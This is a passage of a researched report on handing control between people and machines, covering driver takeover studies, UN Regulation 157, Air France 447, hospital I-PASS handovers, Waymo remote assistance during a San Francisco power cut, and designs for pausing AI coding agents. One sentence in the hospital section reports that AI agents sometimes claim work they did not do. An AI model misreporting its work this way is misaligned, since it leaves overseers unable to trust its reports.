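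Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a shorter period in two simulator experiments. Steering and speed settled within 8 to 10 seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance, which reflect stress, took longer. This may not conflict with the result from Merat's group, who measured how much the car wandered in its lane, while Gruden and colleagues measured movements of the steering wheel. The last period Gruden and colleagues compared also began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have detected a slow improvement over 40 seconds. Skin conductance was still falling at that point.

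At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 meters every second. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond travels 108 meters in that time, and one who needs another 35 seconds to steady the car travels well over a kilometer more. Unsteady steering may do little harm on an empty road, but it matters if the car handed over control because of roadworks with narrow lanes.

### Drivers who saw the danger and did not act

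Drivers can also fail to take over when their eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly. After half an hour, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not avoid.

Reminders kept the drivers looking ahead and holding the wheel. But even with the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some of them hit the car, so the crashes can't all be explained by drivers sensibly choosing to run over a bag instead of swerving.

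Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the automation to deal with the object. The drivers had completed the physical steps of a takeover before the danger appeared, but did not understand that they needed to act. A longer time budget wouldn't necessarily help a driver who is waiting for the car to brake. A clear takeover request might, because the driver would then know that the car won't manage alone. The drivers in these experiments received no such request, so the result is more relevant to supervised driving than to eyes-off driving.

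### UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for eyes-off driving is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157*. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

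The driver must stay available and may not sleep. If they leave the seat or unbuckle their seat belt, the car has to issue a takeover request. It also has to check for signs of alertness, such as blinking or head movements.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody does. For an unplanned event, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds, and it must keep driving while it waits.

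If the driver still hasn't taken control, the car begins a fallback that the regulation calls a minimal risk maneuver. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the maneuver, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. It then turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and the driver can still take over while it slows. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

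The 10 seconds are therefore not a deadline after which nobody is driving, as in many of the experiments. But they require the car to know about planned events a long way ahead. At a speed v, in meters per second, it needs

10v + v² ÷ (2 × 4)

meters, where the first part is the wait and the second is the stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Distance to stop | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 200 m |
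| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 520 m |

A map can show the end of a motorway from 520 meters away, but a camera may not be able to identify an obstacle at that distance. When an obstacle appears closer than that, protection has to come mostly from the car's own braking and steering.

Ten seconds is longer than the average takeover time in nearly all the experiments, and leaves about as much buffer as Liang and colleagues calculate. But the drivers in Merat's study needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control.

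The regulation also partly addresses distraction. According to UNECE, the car must switch off built-in displays used for other activities, such as watching a film, as soon as it issues a takeover request. This doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld phone or reading a book, although handheld devices delay takeovers much more than hands-free visual tasks do.

### Eyes-off cars in 2026

According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, only Mercedes-Benz and BMW offered eyes-off driving in Germany, and both gave it up in 2026. Mercedes had sold its system, Drive Pilot, since May 2022. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the system worked at up to 60 km/h at first and later up to 95 km/h, and that the revised S-Class and EQS came without it. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW introduced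 its 60 km/h system in 2024 and decided to drop it from the revised 7 Series in April 2026.

American buyers lost their only choice as well. The US version of Drive Pilot worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Jacobs adds in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that owners had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year.

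Both companies found that the system cost too much for the few situations in which it worked. Higher speeds would have made it more useful, but auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports that Drive Pilot's computers didn't have the capacity to handle speeds above 95 km/h.

It is less clear whether Mercedes will try again. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company plans to skip to level 4, where no driver needs to step in. Auto.cz cites several Mercedes managers, some speaking as late as October 2026, who say an eyes-off system for speeds up to 130 km/h is still in development but has no launch date. These reports suggest that Mercedes has postponed eyes-off driving rather than abandoned it.

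In the meantime, Mercedes is launching level 2 systems that handle more roads but require the driver to watch all the time. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech* that selected owners in California get early access in December 2026, and that drivers may take their hands off the wheel on some highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h).

This change removes both the 10-second wait and the permission to look away. A level 2 driver may get no warning and have to notice the car's mistake unaided, as Victor's drivers had to. During a test drive for Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, the car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle, and the tester had to grab the wheel. The incident illustrates how little time a supervising driver may have, though one drive before the launch can't show how often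 this happens.

### The newest UN rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to AFP's report in the Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, monitor the system on the road, and equip vehicles to record safety data. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

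WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UN official told AFP they would take effect in January 2027. The official's date is more credible because the official is secretary of the working group that prepared the rules.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes an amendment proposed in May 2026. The amendment specifies a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157. It also refers to whether a person's gaze is on the driving task, which suggests that the rules cover cars that may hand over to a driver as well as driverless ones.

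China, which helped write the global rules, is drafting its own mandatory standards for levels 3 and 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these will include stronger requirements for training and informing users. Training could help drivers take over faster, since practice cut takeover time by about a second in the studies Zhang and colleagues collected.

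The new UN rules do not cover assisted driving, so they set no time budget for the level 2 systems that Mercedes now sells in place of Drive Pilot.

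## What makes a handover go smoothly?

Drivers can have enough time to take control and still start badly because they don't know why the car is handing over or whether it has stopped steering. Pilots have a procedure for making clear who is in control. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends it to all pilots, especially students and instructors, because many accidents had happened when pilots misunderstood who was flying.

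### The three-step exchange

When a flight instructor hands control to a student, the instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats "You have the flight controls". The instructor should also look to see that the student has them.

The first phrase is only an offer, so the instructor keeps flying until the student answers, which is when control passes. If the instructor let go without an answer, nobody might be flying the aircraft. The instructor then repeats the phrase to confirm hearing the answer, because the student might otherwise not know whether the instructor is still steering.

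When student pilots hand control back, the FAA tells them to keep flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls". That way, if someone mishears a phrase, two people are flying the aircraft for a moment instead of no one, which is usually less dangerous.

The instructor keeps authority and can take the controls at any time by calmly announcing it. The student must then let go completely, because anxious students can be strong enough to fight the instructor for control of the aircraft. In AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, a flight instructor describes a pilot on a practical exam whose hands and feet crept back to the controls while the instructor was setting up a stall.

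A car can follow the same sequence. Its takeover request is the offer, and the driver answers by steering or braking. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving while it waits, as the instructor does. A distinct sound or light can then confirm that the automation is off. The visual check is harder to copy, since a hand on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver is steering.

### Air France 447

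On the night of June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic throttles disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls". Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

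The autopilot disconnected before anyone had accepted control. An alarm and a light alerted the crew to this but did not indicate the cause. Three seconds later, the screen that lists faults still showed nothing that indicated an airspeed problem. It did show a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made the crew fear they were flying too fast.

The copilot pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had already been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected, so they may not have registered another alarm. The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid. When the copilot later did the right thing and lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

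Handovers between the pilots failed as well. The captain had not named his deputy in front of both copilots before he left. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced copilot, in the left seat, quickly took the lead without anyone saying so. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, he said "controls to the left" and took priority, but his colleague took it back almost at once without a word. The captain returned seconds later. The copilots told him they had lost control and "tried everything". He hadn't seen how the climb began and had little time to ask.

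A message from the autopilot that the airspeed was unreliable might not have prevented the first sharp pull, which the investigators attributed largely to surprise, but it could have helped during the climb. The climb lasted about a minute, the engines and controls still worked, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The investigators also found that crews in similar incidents had not applied the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed, so this crew was not unusual in failing to connect the symptoms with the procedure.

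### What the message must contain

A receiver needs six things from a handover message. Flight 447 illustrates what can happen without them.

| Part of the message | What the receiver can do with it | What happened on flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the handover | Choose the right procedure | No message said that the airspeed was unreliable |
| Present state | Avoid acting on a wrong picture | The crew got a series of separate fault messages |
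| What has been tried | Avoid repeating it, and use the results | The captain heard only that the copilots had "tried everything" |
| What is pending | Finish or cancel it | The captain left no instructions for the stormy zone ahead |
| Time left | Decide whether to investigate or act | No message told the crew how quickly a climb at that height would lead to a stall |
| Request for acknowledgment | Accept control, or say that they can't | The autopilot disconnected without waiting for an answer |

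A driver with ten seconds can't take in all six. An urgent message should start with the reason and the most urgent action, such as "Lane closed ahead, steer left", and leave the rest to a display. If the machine can't keep control until someone responds, the message should come before the machine reaches its limit. The autopilot on flight 447 may have been unable to give such a warning, because the airspeed readings became inconsistent within seconds.

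### The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested whether a standard handover format reduces harm. A doctor handing over patients at the end of a shift may forget to mention a test result or a worrying symptom. A program called I-PASS gives doctors a fixed order, with each letter standing for a step: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver (Harvard Medical School, *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half*). In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so that the outgoing one can correct them.

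Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested the I-PASS program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and then counted again at the same time of year. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions. Research nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors judged each one without knowing which period it came from.

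| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, or about one fewer harmed patient for every 70 admissions. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Unpreventable harm changed only slightly, by an amount easily explained by chance. This supports the idea that the program helped, because a general change in the patients or the record-keeping would probably have affected unpreventable harm too.

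The study had no comparison group, however, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the drop in errors. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether the program had started. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and at one of them they dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would be about 17%. Handovers improved at all nine, including the three where errors didn't clearly fall, so a better handover doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

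In a later study of 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017, harmful events fell by almost half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). But the doctors in training reported these events themselves, and the program may have changed what they chose to report. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analyzed 705 written handovers. Eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications didn't change significantly. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because many surgical complications have little to do with handovers.

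Structured handovers between people probably reduce harm, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Starmer and colleagues introduced the format together with workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so it is unclear which part of the program helped. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review of handovers between departments, concludes that structured handover tools depend on training and on the receiver taking part. It warns against using them merely to complete a form.

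The results are more relevant to AI agents than to cars. A developer taking over from an agent, like a doctor taking over a patient, usually has a few minutes to read and ask questions, while a driver has seconds. Software can also fill in every heading each time, so forgotten items should be less of a problem. But agents sometimes report work they didn't do, so a complete message can still be false. Machine handovers most often lack the synthesis by the receiver. Clicking "OK" acknowledges the message but doesn't show that the person understood it.

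### Gradual transfer and blended control

The autopilot on flight 447 passed control all at once. A designer can instead spread the transfer over several seconds by combining both parties' inputs:

combined input = a × machine's input + (1 − a) × person's input

The weight a runs from 1, when the machine has full control, to 0, when the person does. Suppose a car passes control to the driver at a steady rate over five seconds, so that a is 0.8 after one second. If the machine is steering straight ahead at that moment and the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left, the car responds as if the driver had turned it only 2 degrees. This may be fine on an empty road, where the driver has time to get used to steering, but it is dangerous if the driver has just seen an obstacle that the machine missed.

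Blending can also produce a worse action than either the person or the machine would have taken alone. If the machine steers 10 degrees right to avoid an obstacle and the driver steers 10 degrees left, weighting the two equally sends the car straight into the obstacle.

The weight can depend on the person's input instead of a timetable. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a scheme by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa in which the robot predicts what the person is trying to do. The robot hardly interferes while the person's input fits the prediction, and corrects it more strongly when it doesn't. This helps someone with an unsteady hand on a joystick, but the robot also overrides a person who has changed their mind or noticed something new. Dragan and Srinivasa found that forceful help made performance worse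 when the prediction was wrong, and that people disliked it.

*Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 32 used systems that blend human and machine inputs, and only 12 used systems that pass control between the two. The evidence from users is limited, since 41 of the papers had fewer than two participants and the median among the rest was 10.

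Haptic steering lets the driver feel what the machine is doing, so the machine's effort isn't hidden. A motor gently turns the steering wheel toward the machine's preferred path, and the driver can go along with it or push against it. In 2012 Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested this with 42 people in a driving simulator. With haptic guidance, drivers' largest departures from the middle of the lane in curves were 11% smaller than without it, and they corrected the steering 16% less often. Full automation reduced the largest departures by 35%, but left the driver only supervising.

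But drivers may come to depend on the guidance. In 2015 Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter had 32 people drive with several versions of it, then switched it off without warning. Drivers who had received continuous guidance steered worse for a short time afterward, but those whose guidance had come on only when they strayed more than half a meter from the middle of the lane did not. Both kinds prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle, but the forces on the wheel suggested that driver and machine sometimes worked against each other.

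The greatest drawback of sharing control is that neither party may know who is in charge. The A330 adds the two pilots' sidestick inputs together unless one pilot takes priority, and moving one stick doesn't move the other. Near the end of flight 447, both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time, and neither could tell by feel how much of the aircraft's response came from the other. Linked controls or a haptic wheel would make the other party's input easier to notice, but there would still need to be a rule for who gives way.

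### When the robot can also take control

Traded control makes it clearer who is in charge, but only if the two parties don't keep taking control from each other. Chiou and colleagues studied this with a wheeled robot that a person could either drive with a joypad or send to a point on a map. They compared an arrangement where only the person could switch between these modes with one where software could switch as well.

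The software compared the robot's speed toward its goal with the speed an ideal planner would expect. To ignore brief dips, it smoothed the difference:

new average = 0.06 × latest difference + 0.94 × previous average

The first version switched control whenever this average exceeded 0.07 meters per second. A stationary robot had a difference of 0.1, so the average crossed the threshold after 20 readings. This version switched far too often in a pilot test, so the researchers replaced it with graded rules. The new rules also did not switch control while the robot was reversing, because a reversing driver is often trying to get out of a tight spot.

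The first experiment used a simulated robot and 16 people. At some points artificial noise interfered with the robot's sensors, and at others the person had to solve puzzles while the robot was on its way. Participants finished in 374 seconds on average when the software could also switch, compared with 418 when only they could. They also solved the puzzles faster and rated their workload at 33 out of 100 instead of 44.

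Some of these gains probably came from practice, because all the participants had done the version without software help seven months earlier. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four people. It may have helped mainly by reassuring participants. One said that even if they completely neglected the robot, it would "do something meaningful".

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, where 12 people searched offices for stuffed animals that stood for disaster victims. This time the order of the arrangements varied, so practice could not favor any of them.

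| Arrangement | Average time | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives throughout | 366 s | none |
| Only the person can switch | 328 s | 9.1 |
| Person and software can both switch | 350 s | 15.1 |

Being able to switch helped people, but letting the software switch too brought no further gain. People were 22 seconds slower on average when both could switch, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. On average, the software started 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and the person started the other 11.7, which is more than when only the person could switch. People probably made the extra switches to take control back.

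Chiou and colleagues describe how this happened. An operator would drive closer to a hazard sign to read it, while the software's goal for the robot was still the middle of the room. The software counted the detour as poor progress and switched to automatic driving, and the operator switched back. After each switch, the software could not start another for a couple of seconds, but the conflicts lasted longer than that. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have switched more often for people who were already struggling.

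The software announced each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen, so people knew who had control. It didn't tell them why it had switched or wait for them to agree. Chiou and colleagues suggest that it should explain why it switches and try to infer what the operator intends. They also suggest negotiation, in which an operator could refuse to hand over mid-maneuver and the software could insist on a switch in a critical situation.

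Negotiation takes time, so someone still needs the final say. A simpler remedy is to design the software so that, after the operator takes control back, it does not switch again for the same reason until the situation changes. An exception makes sense when the person may be unable to respond, as with an F-16 pilot who has passed out.

### Pausing and resuming an AI agent

An AI agent can usually hand over control without blending or a struggle because most of its work can wait, but it has to stop where waiting does no harm. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a machine's state live if it can still reach its goal from there, perhaps with human help, and a dead end if it can't. A Mars rover in safe mode keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits. If its battery died permanently, the rover would be in a dead end.

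Zilberstein calls a system strong if it always stays in a safe state until a person acts, even when that person is slow or makes mistakes. To achieve this, he proposes planning first to avoid dead ends and only then to reach the goal efficiently. The guarantee depends on assumptions about people, including that someone will eventually respond.

For a coding agent, a safe point to hand over control is usually between two complete changes. If an agent is halfway through renaming a function used in 40 files, stopping immediately leaves a program that doesn't run. It should finish the renaming or undo it, stop any background processes it started, and only then report that it has paused. The developer should wait for that report before editing, because if both work on a file at the same time, whoever saves last may overwrite the other's changes. The developer also needs a way to stop the agent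 immediately when an action must not finish, such as deleting the wrong folder.

Once the agent has paused, the developer needs a way to change the plan or the work without losing what was right. The users Yan and colleagues interviewed found existing ways too coarse, because letting the agent continue could spread its mistake and restarting it lost the good steps too. VibeTrace therefore lets the user go back to any earlier step and start a new branch from there.

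One user asked an agent to build a web app that suggests meals, and it chose a visual style without consulting him. He went back to the step just before the agent started building, which kept their earlier discussion of the features, and told it to settle the design first. It asked him several questions before writing any code, and he preferred the result.

This is a promising design with little evidence behind it so far. Eight expert users tried VibeTrace and liked being able to intervene. The researchers also report that an agent's success rate on 20 held-out programming tasks rose from 65% to 68% after it learned from corrections, but those corrections came from an automatic script that knew whether each answer was right. Nobody has yet measured whether people repair an agent's work faster or better this way. Going back a step also can't unsend an email the agent has sent.

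Handing control back to the agent needs as much care as the first handover. An agent that read a file before the pause may continue to work from the old version, much as the NASA robot described earlier lacked information about what its user had moved. The agent's software can list every file that changed during the pause and make the agent reread them. The developer has to explain why they made the changes and which parts of the old plan still apply, because the software can't work that out.

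### Two messages about the same failure

Suppose an agent is copying 60,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. It stops when it reaches some dates it can't interpret. A bad handover message might read:

> I moved most of the records, but problems with the date formats kept me from completing the migration. How would you like to proceed?

Nothing in this message is false, but the developer can't tell whether customers are seeing incomplete data, whether the agent is still running, or how urgent the problem is. The last sentence asks for a decision without giving the options. A good message would be longer:

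> **Reason:** I stopped because 312 records have dates such as 03/04/2021, which could mean March 4 or April 3.  
> **Present state:** The new table has 41,200 of the 60,000 records. The shop still uses the old table, which I haven't changed. Nothing is running.  
> **Tried:** I looked for a country in each of the 312 records to settle the format, but the field is empty.  
> **Pending:** I still have to copy 18,800 records, including these 312. Switching the shop to the new table will need your approval.  
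> **Time left:** The sales report reads the new table at 2:00 a.m. It will be incomplete unless we finish by then or you postpone it.  
> **Your reply:** Which date format should I use? If you'd rather fix the records yourself, you can reply "I have it". I won't change anything until you answer.

The developer can now decide in about a minute. The software should take the record counts and the list of running processes directly from the system.

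Suppose the developer replies "I have it", corrects the 312 dates, and deletes 14 duplicate customers found among the records not yet copied. If the developer then tells the agent to continue but doesn't mention the deletion, the agent will find 14 fewer records than it expects, and may treat this as data loss and restore them from a backup. In a good return message, the developer would tell the agent that the dates are now correct, that the 14 deletions were deliberate, and that it should copy the rest and stop before switching the shop to the new table.

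Before it resumes, the agent should repeat the task in its own words, including the number of records left to copy. The right number is now 18,786. If the agent answers 18,800, it hasn't accounted for the deletions, and the developer can correct it before copying resumes.

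## What changes when one person supervises many machines?

A developer may need only a minute to answer one agent's question, but five other agents may need answers in that same minute. Supervision can therefore fail even if each handover is well designed, because every agent depends on the same person's attention.

### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can run effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again, which includes understanding its situation and deciding what it should do. The formula is

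machines per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot drives for 20 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 4 minutes. One person can then run 20/4 + 1 = 6 robots. While one robot drives for 20 minutes, the person helps the other five for 4 minutes each and returns just as the first one stops.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it gets no more done. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may work alone for longer, but it can take so long to instruct that fan-out falls. Neglect time also depends on the person, because someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner.

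### Why the formula is optimistic

Six robots is the best case, in which they need help one after another at perfect intervals. If all six stop together, the last one waits 20 minutes before the person gets to it. Without such bad luck, some robots will still stop at the same time, while at other times none needs help. Queueing theory gives the average result if driving and interaction times vary at random (following exponential distributions) around 20 and 4 minutes:

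| Robots | Average wait for help | Robots driving, on average | Share of time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 min | 1.6 | 32% |
| 4 | 2.6 min | 3.0 | 60% |
| 6 | 5.7 min | 4.0 | 81% |
| 8 | 10.4 min | 4.6 | 93% |

The formula implies that five of the six robots are driving at any moment, but in this case only four are. Adding two more robots nearly doubles the average wait and keeps only 0.6 more driving. The effect of waiting depends on the fallback. A robot that waits in a parking space loses time, while a car that waits at an intersection also holds up everyone behind it.

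Switching between machines takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which one to help and then work out what it was doing. They think this second step is probably the greatest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If working that out adds 2 minutes to each interaction in the example, fan-out drops from 6 to 4.3. Software can choose the next robot, but the person may not know why it chose that one. A poor rule could also keep sending the person back to a robot they should abandon, such as one with a broken wheel.

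The formula also leaves out missed errors. With 20 minutes between reviews, the average task times in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues give a fan-out of 2.9 for people who fixed the hidden defect and 4.4 for those who didn't. Repair time explains part of the gap, but a supervisor can also raise fan-out by checking less.

Both the formula and the table assume that machines need help independently of one another, but a power cut or a faulty software update can stop all of them at once.

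### Two hundred searchers and one supervisor

A person can supervise far more machines if a machine that needs attention can keep working while it waits. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009), people supervised 200 simulated robots that searched a wilderness for five missing persons. The robots also found objects, and the supervisor had to decide whether each one came from a missing person's backpack. If one did, that was a reason to search the surrounding area closely.

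Hardin and Goodrich compared three arrangements. In the first, only the robots could change what they were doing, and the supervisor only classified objects. In the second, only the supervisor could change what the robots were doing, so robots that finished an area often stopped and waited for instructions. In the third, either could make changes, and a robot without instructions chose its own next area.

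The first experiment had 12 participants. Doubling the number of irrelevant objects made them slower to classify what the robots found, but had no clear effect on how many missing persons they located. The second experiment had 18 participants and gave the robots weaker sensors, so that it mattered more where they searched:

| Who could redirect the robots | Calculated chance of success | Robots' idle time | Ground covered | Average time to classify an object |
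|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots only | Lowest | 0% | Almost 90% | 163 time steps |
| Supervisor only | Second | 18% | Under 55% | 923 time steps |
| Both | About 57% | 0% | 63% | 550 time steps |

The robots covered the most ground on their own but searched too many of the wrong places. Supervisors chose better places but couldn't keep 200 robots busy, and they wasted some of the robots' time by sending them to distant areas when others were closer. Supervisors found about as many missing people when only they could redirect the robots as when the robots could also redirect themselves, so letting the robots choose as well mainly reduced the supervisors' work.

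Hardin and Goodrich draw two requirements from this. Machines must be able to make progress without waiting for a person, and the display must let the person quickly see and change several machines' plans. Their conclusion adds a third, that the person and the machines should be good at different things. The idle time supports the first requirement, but the second is their judgment, because they didn't compare displays.

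The task also suited large numbers. If one searcher stopped, the other 199 could carry on. A car that stops in the street, by contrast, can block the cars behind it.

### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has remote staff who help when a car is unsure. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company says these staff answer questions from the cars but don't watch them. A car might ask whether a passenger has left or which way to go around an obstacle. Any available person with the right training answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool.

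The staff may give information or suggest a path, which the car can reject. They may not steer, brake or drive. The one partial exception is a tool that lets a specially trained team prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. The cars made more than 400,000 trips a week, so there was at most about 1.8 minutes of staff time per trip. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars send them questions. If each question took half a minute, each car would have to go at least 21 minutes between questions for one person to handle 43 cars.

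Waymo and six other companies did not tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles request remote help when he wrote to them, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo said the number isn't material to judging its system because its cars resolve most requests themselves before a person answers.

The answers can also be wrong. The same report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car was able to reject bad advice, but it relied on incorrect information from a remote worker.

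### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new.

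In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to far exceed their usual number, and answers slowed down. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

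A queue can build up this suddenly because it stays short until requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and usually receive 60. If a power cut doubles that to 120, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes three minutes to reach the front. The real queue would grow more slowly, since waiting cars make no new requests, but each one may be blocking others.

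Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

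The backlog also affected the phone line that emergency services use to have a car moved. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and that one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city received most of its reports about the cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so the suspension came too late to prevent much of the disruption. The city says its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

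In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, because waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car. It became a problem when many cars used it at once and the company didn't limit their number soon enough. But the confirmation rule was part of the system's design, and it made the cars depend on staff when the staff were busiest.

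Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as having no power, so cars there send fewer requests. The second change is more important because one person's decision replaces many separate answers. At the March 2026 hearing, however, Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

More staff might not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if each remote worker sees only one car at a time.

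### When agents compete for one person's answers

AI agents can form a similar queue. Suppose one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each could ask the developer, look for the answer in old records, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this choice mathematically. It extends the expected-value rule for asking to a person who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

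An agent in the model doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. If the chance that they do is p, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability α, then after k failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, this chance falls from 30% for the first search to 21% after one failure and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

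For an agent with no other work to do, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The first is how many failures the agent should accept before it asks. The second is how many it should accept before it stops searching, once it has asked and is waiting. After asking, another search is worthwhile while the person is unavailable if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period ÷ a) > cost of a search

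where a is the chance that the person is available in any one period. A successful search saves the person from answering and saves the agent an average wait of 1/a periods.

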